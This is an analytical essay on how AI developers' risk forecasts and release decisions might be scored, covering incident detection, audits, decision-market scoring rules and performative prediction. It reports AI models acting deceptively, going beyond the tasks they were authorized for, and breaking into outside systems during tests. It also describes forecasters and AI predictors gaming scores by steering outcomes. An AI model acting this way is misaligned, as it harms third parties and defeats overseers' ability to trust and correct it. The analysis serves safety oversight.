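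The two can favour opposite decisions. Suppose three companies have models that would help the same attackers equally well, and releasing any one of them is enough to create a 0.5% chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe. If only one company holds back, it pays $1 billion and the risk stays the same. If all three hold back, they pay $3 billion and remove an expected loss of $5 billion. Each company's decision to release would score well on marginal risk, even though the three releases together made the world worse off. This is a reason to prefer a threshold that applies to every company over one that each company sets for itself.

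### Tests and incidents that changed decisions

Tests sometimes stop a release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bad test results can therefore outweigh the commercial cost of a delay, at least when the delay is several weeks.

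If the tests exaggerated the problem, OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 over a false alarm, and incident records will never show the error because the public never used the model.

Actual incidents have also influenced decisions. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after models misbehaved in a series of cases.

Developers can also drop their commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, while Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, lists it among the company's retreats on safety.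 Version 3 also introduced the risk reports, so Anthropic began publishing regular forecasts at the same time as it gave up the rule that had linked such judgements to a fixed action.

Anthropic has also revised two of the thresholds, with new wording in the August report. Mowshowitz finds the new threshold for automated research harder to follow but acceptable. The threshold for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human expertise, and he worries that this leaves out other routes to a weapon.

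Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to get around its threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. On this view, the decision depends mostly on the company's judgement at the time, and the written threshold has little effect. Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger grounds when a pending release prompts the change.

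A scorer can still evaluate a forecast after the developer revises its threshold, by calculating the decision loss under the threshold in force when the developer made the forecast and again under the new one. If the forecast called for a delay under the old threshold but a release under the new one, the public would know that the policy change had determined the decision. This requires the developer to publish each threshold with a date and in enough detail for others to apply it.

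### Incidents that nobody noticed

Metric M assumes that an operator knows at once when an engine has failed, but AI developers have missed failures for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

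Anthropic found three of these incidents in July by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the company began that search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

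The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR later judged Opus 4.6 safer, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incidents. That statement was still correct, since the January incident happened in a test before the release, without the usual safeguards. But the incident shows that a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than a lack of incidents, and how much weaker depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them.

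Incident counts also need a suitable denominator. The first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The second rate is nearly 10,000 times the first, but the two figures cover different models and count different things, and the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A developer can't learn from either rate how often a released model would do something similar in ordinary use.

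Someone must also decide what kind of failure each incident was. Calvin points out that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A scorer relying on the first account would have recorded no misalignment. Under the later one, the same events are evidence against a low forecast, but only as precursors, because none was close to a catastrophe.

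### Outside assessors, audits and reporting laws

New laws should bring more incidents to light. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require it within 72 hours from January 2027. But these deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so incidents that nobody notices will still go unreported. The definitions are also narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so break-ins like those of 2026 would probably not qualify on that ground. A law meant to help score forecasts should also cover near misses.

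Audits could reveal whether the safeguards that a forecast relies on work as the developer describes them, though an audit of procedures doesn't by itself test the forecast. An auditor who traced a sample of messages from every source could have noticed that the biological filters weren't running on contractors' traffic. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In December 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

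Embedded assessors see more than outside ones. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems similar to what employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. Assessors who work at several companies can also make their forecasts comparable. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

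Assessors who have access to a company are not necessarily independent of it. Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last objection is the strongest. Bank supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement or forbid it to use its own model, yet banks still understated their risk. METR can publish its disagreement, which may embarrass a company but can't stop a release.

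Even without that power, assessors could provide much of what is needed to score forecasts. Before each risk report, the developer could give them numerical forecasts of events that happen often enough to be counted, such as unauthorized access to outside systems or failures of a particular filter. The assessors would define the events in advance, search the transcripts themselves and publish the totals, including those that contradicted the forecasts. METR's request for transcripts has already led Anthropic to find an incident that its own search had missed.

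## Rules for scoring a forecaster whose forecast chooses the action

Outside assessors can check a developer's forecasts against real incidents only for models that the developer later uses or releases. A forecaster who knows this can sometimes improve her score by influencing the decision, even under a proper scoring rule and even if she doesn't care what the developer does. Researchers have looked for rules that remove this incentive, mostly in work on decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In these markets, people bet on the result of each available action, and a decision-maker then picks the action with the best odds.

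### How a proper score can reward a bad choice

Suppose a developer will release one of two models, A or B, and asks a forecaster how likely each is to cause a serious incident in its first month. The correct probabilities are 30% for A and 95% for B. The developer releases the model with the lower forecast and scores only that forecast, using the Brier score.

If the forecaster is honest, the developer releases A, and her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21 (lower is better). If she claims that A has a 99% chance of an incident, the developer releases B, and her expected score improves to 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, even though the chance of an incident rises from 30% to 95%. Her score improves because B's near-certain failure is easier to predict than A's uncertain outcome, and her lie about A goes unpenalized because nobody sees what would have happened if the developer had released it.

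In a decision market, a forecaster earns the difference between her score and the previous forecaster's, so she can also gain by steering the decision towards an action she knows something new about. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

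She earns points for discovering that solar is a poor investment only if the company chooses solar. If she reports just that discovery, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point.

### Taking every action with some probability

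Othman and Sandholm formalized this problem in 2010 and proved that no scoring rule can reliably reward honesty in a decision market if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result, showing that a strictly proper score for the forecasts of all actions is possible only if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

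Suppose the developer will certainly not release model B. Two forecasters who disagree only about B then expect the same score from any given report. Whichever report is best for one is also best for the other, so no scoring rule can make each of them do best only by reporting her own belief.

If every action does have some chance, the solution is to divide an ordinary proper score by the probability of the action taken:

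score = S(p, y) / d,

where p is the forecast for that action, y is the outcome and d is the probability with which the decision-maker chose the action. An action with a 1% chance gets a weight of 1/0.01, or 100. Since 1% × 100 = 1, the forecast for that action counts in full on average, just as it would if the decision-maker took the action every time. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per student. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to come up.

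The table applies this to the two models, assuming the developer releases the one with the lower forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time.

| Forecasts | Expected score, no randomising | Expected score, randomising without weights | Expected score, randomising with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 30% for A, 95% for B | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.258 |
| Dishonest: 99% for A, 95% for B | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.734 |

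Randomising alone changes little, because the lie about A gets a bad score only one time in 100. With the weights, that bad score counts 100 times as much, so lying no longer improves the forecaster's expected score.

The weights also make individual scores vary widely. If the developer releases B on the 1% chance and no incident follows, the honest forecast of 95% gets a score of about 90. When scores determine payments, the decision-maker needs a budget for such cases, because the largest possible payment grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. If the largest possible payment before weighting is 1,000 dollars and the budget is 100,000 dollars, every action must have a probability of at least 1%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market by trading securities, with the same expected payoffs.

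A bigger problem is that the decision-maker must be willing to take an action she believes is worse. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to do so is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager hiring staff. It is even less credible when lives are at stake. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, releasing it with 1% probability to keep the forecaster honest would add an expected loss of 500 million dollars.

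### Randomising a release across users

A developer could instead give the model to a random 1% of users. Each user's access is then a separate decision, and the outcomes in that group get a weight of 100. An airline could likewise reduce censoring by leaving a few randomly chosen parts in service.

This suits forecasts of fairly common misbehaviour that affects one conversation at a time. Even then, it needs a lot of traffic. If users have a million conversations, about 10,000 will be with the new model, and a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations will probably occur only once.

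The selection must also be random. A staged release that starts with trusted testers gives attackers no chance of being included, and no weight can correct for a probability of zero. But including attackers is dangerous. If 100 users want to misuse the model, a random 1% sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and one attacker may be enough to harm people who never used the model. A partial release also can't show what happens when a model is widely available, for example if users share ways around its safeguards.

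### Paying the forecaster by results

A decision-maker who won't randomise can ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for every action. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) identifies the payments that lead a forecaster to recommend the best action when the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. The decision-maker's utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. Apart from a few special cases, the payment must rise in proportion to this utility, as if the forecaster owned shares in the result.

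Selling her the shares at a rising price also gives her a reason to state honestly how well she expects the action to turn out. Let the utility u be 1 if the released model causes no incident and 0 if it does. The forecaster recommends a model, reports the utility m that she expects from it, and receives

m × u − m²/2.

This is what she would earn by buying m shares at a price that rises steadily from 0 to m. If the true expected utility is μ, her expected payment is mμ − m²/2, which is highest when m equals μ. She can expect 0.245 for recommending A with an honest report of 0.7, but only about 0.001 for recommending B with an honest report of 0.05. Exaggerating by reporting 0.9 for A would lower her expected payment to 0.225.

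Decision loss works in nearly the same way. A forecaster with a fixed number of shares loses in proportion to the decision-maker's loss, so she does best by giving the advice that minimizes that loss. It also has a similar disadvantage, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can't strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the recommendation and its expected utility. If utility is measured in money, a certain loss of a million dollars has the same expected utility as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a billion. A forecaster could report one as the other without lowering her expected payment, although a regulator would want to know which it was.

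In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that adding a suitably scaled proper score can also reward accurate forecasts. If the scale is too large, though, the original problem returns. Suppose the forecaster receives u minus λ times her Brier score. Recommending A then earns her 0.7 − 0.21λ on average and recommending B earns 0.05 − 0.0475λ, so she does better by recommending B if λ is above 4.

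Paying several forecasters by results raises two further problems. None of them must be able to profit from the project's failure, which rules out betting against it as traders could in an ordinary market. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that such payments generally reward even forecasters whose information turns out to be useless.

### Forecasters with their own stake

These results assume that the forecaster cares only about her score, but a developer also cares about revenue and competition. In the earlier example of a possible trillion-dollar catastrophe, a delay cost $1 billion, while a release had an expected cost of $5 billion to society but only $0.1 billion to the developer.

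Suppose a regulator charges the developer a share c of society's loss on top of its own. The developer's expected cost, in billions of dollars, is then 1 + c for a delay and 0.1 + 5c for a release, so it prefers a delay only if c is above 22.5%. But at that share it would owe 225 billion dollars after a catastrophe, and it could pay only 20 billion. The charge therefore can't change its recommendation unless someone else guarantees the payment or the developer buys insurance.

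Scoring a developer by results also fails if the developer chooses the utility function. A developer that leaves out harm to other people can earn an excellent score for a reckless release. Letting a developer set its own release threshold creates the same problem.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes compensating a forecaster for whatever it loses when the decision-maker takes an action it dislikes. The forecaster then has no reason to favour either decision, so a proper score can reward accuracy. In the example, a regulator would pay the developer $0.9 billion for each delay. The regulator would have to know how much the developer stands to lose, and the developer would gain by exaggerating that loss. Chen and colleagues also note that Boutilier's model assumes the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, whereas holding a model back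 largely determines whether it can do harm.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a developer adds a second safety filter whenever the forecast probability of a successful attack exceeds 10%. The true probability is 30% with one filter and 3% with two. If the forecast is 30%, the developer adds the second filter and the probability falls to 3%, so the forecast looks ten times too high. If the forecast is 3%, the developer does nothing and the probability stays at 30%. No forecast matches the probability it leads to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors who use a prediction of illness to prevent it may make the prediction look less accurate.

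Retraining on recent outcomes doesn't help here. A forecasting model trained on results with two filters forecasts 3%, so the developer removes the second filter, and the next model forecasts 30%. Perdomo and colleagues study when repeated retraining settles on a performatively stable forecast, one that is still correct after people have acted on it. No stable forecast exists in this example because the developer's response changes abruptly at 10%.

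Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, here 30% with one filter and 3% with two. Both remain correct whatever the developer does, provided the forecasts affect attacks only through the choice of filters. If publishing them also attracted attackers, they could still be wrong. The developer can check only the forecast for the number of filters it uses, so randomising or paying by results is again necessary.

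Sometimes several different forecasts would each be correct if published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and under the example's formula, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct.

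But a system that optimizes its Brier score would announce that a run is certain instead of publishing any of these. By the same formula, that announcement raises the probability of a run to 94.6%. The expected score is then 0.054, which is better than the 0.09 for an honest 10%. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering, and a system that improves its score by causing a run is steering.

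In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, the forecasts with the best expected scores were often off by more than 5% to 10%. The researchers can design scores that make this error as small as they like for yes-or-no events if the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events, in a model that includes audits.

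### An AI predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that has no stake in any result, instead of giving the forecaster a stake in good results. The system, called the Predictor, would learn from a fixed dataset to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a broad prior and those data. Its designers could not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what its forecasts cause. They could add later outcomes to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

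This excludes training the Predictor on decision loss, the method researchers used for engine forecasts. Only separate code, called the scaffold, would take costs and preferences into account. It would select what to publish using explicit criteria that people can audit.

The Predictor would treat publishing a forecast as an action with consequences. The scaffold could query it for the probability of an event if the system published a probability of q, and look for a q that equals the result. For the bank, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and could choose 10% because a run is harmful. For the filters, no q matches. The scaffold could then publish the q with the smallest error, just above 10%, although the true probability would be 3%. A guardrail would withhold any forecast that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much, compared with publishing nothing.

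Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit despite the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

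In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major disaster would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards causing one. In their example for R, a disaster would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to make 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

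The illustration assumes that errors are independent, though the bound doesn't, and this makes the illustration much less reassuring. A single flaw, such as underestimating the danger of one kind of advice, could cause thousands of those errors at once, much as separately written aircraft programs tended to fail together.

The argument also assumes that the data are informative, that nobody selected them to steer the result, and that withholding a forecast is the safe choice. The bound doesn't cover misuse, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for preparing the data, but not a finished method. Even if the Predictor worked as intended, a developer could still decide which questions to ask it, which threshold to apply and whether to publish the answers.

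### The cost in data when failures are rare

These proposals only partly address the developer's control over the decision, and they don't address the rarity of the worst outcomes. Randomising with weights removes the developer's incentive to steer a decision to improve its score, but the developer still has outside interests. Paying by results can outweigh those interests only if the payments are large enough and someone other than the developer defines the utility.

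Randomising makes the shortage of failures worse. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the decision-maker takes the action in only 1% of cases, getting that many trials takes about 300,000 cases.

| Share of cases in which the action is taken | Weight | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 200,000 |
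|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 30,000 | 6 million |
| 1% | 100 | 300,000 | 60 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 million | 600 million |

A chat service with hundreds of millions of conversations could collect this much data on ordinary misbehaviour, but a developer that makes ten release decisions a year would take an action that has a 1% chance of being chosen only about once a decade.

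Paying by results avoids the lottery, but as with the Shuttle forecasts, a forecaster who ignores a rare danger will earn more than a careful one until the disaster happens. The disinterested Predictor would have no such incentive, but its probability for a catastrophe that has never happened would still depend on its prior and on any related evidence in its data.
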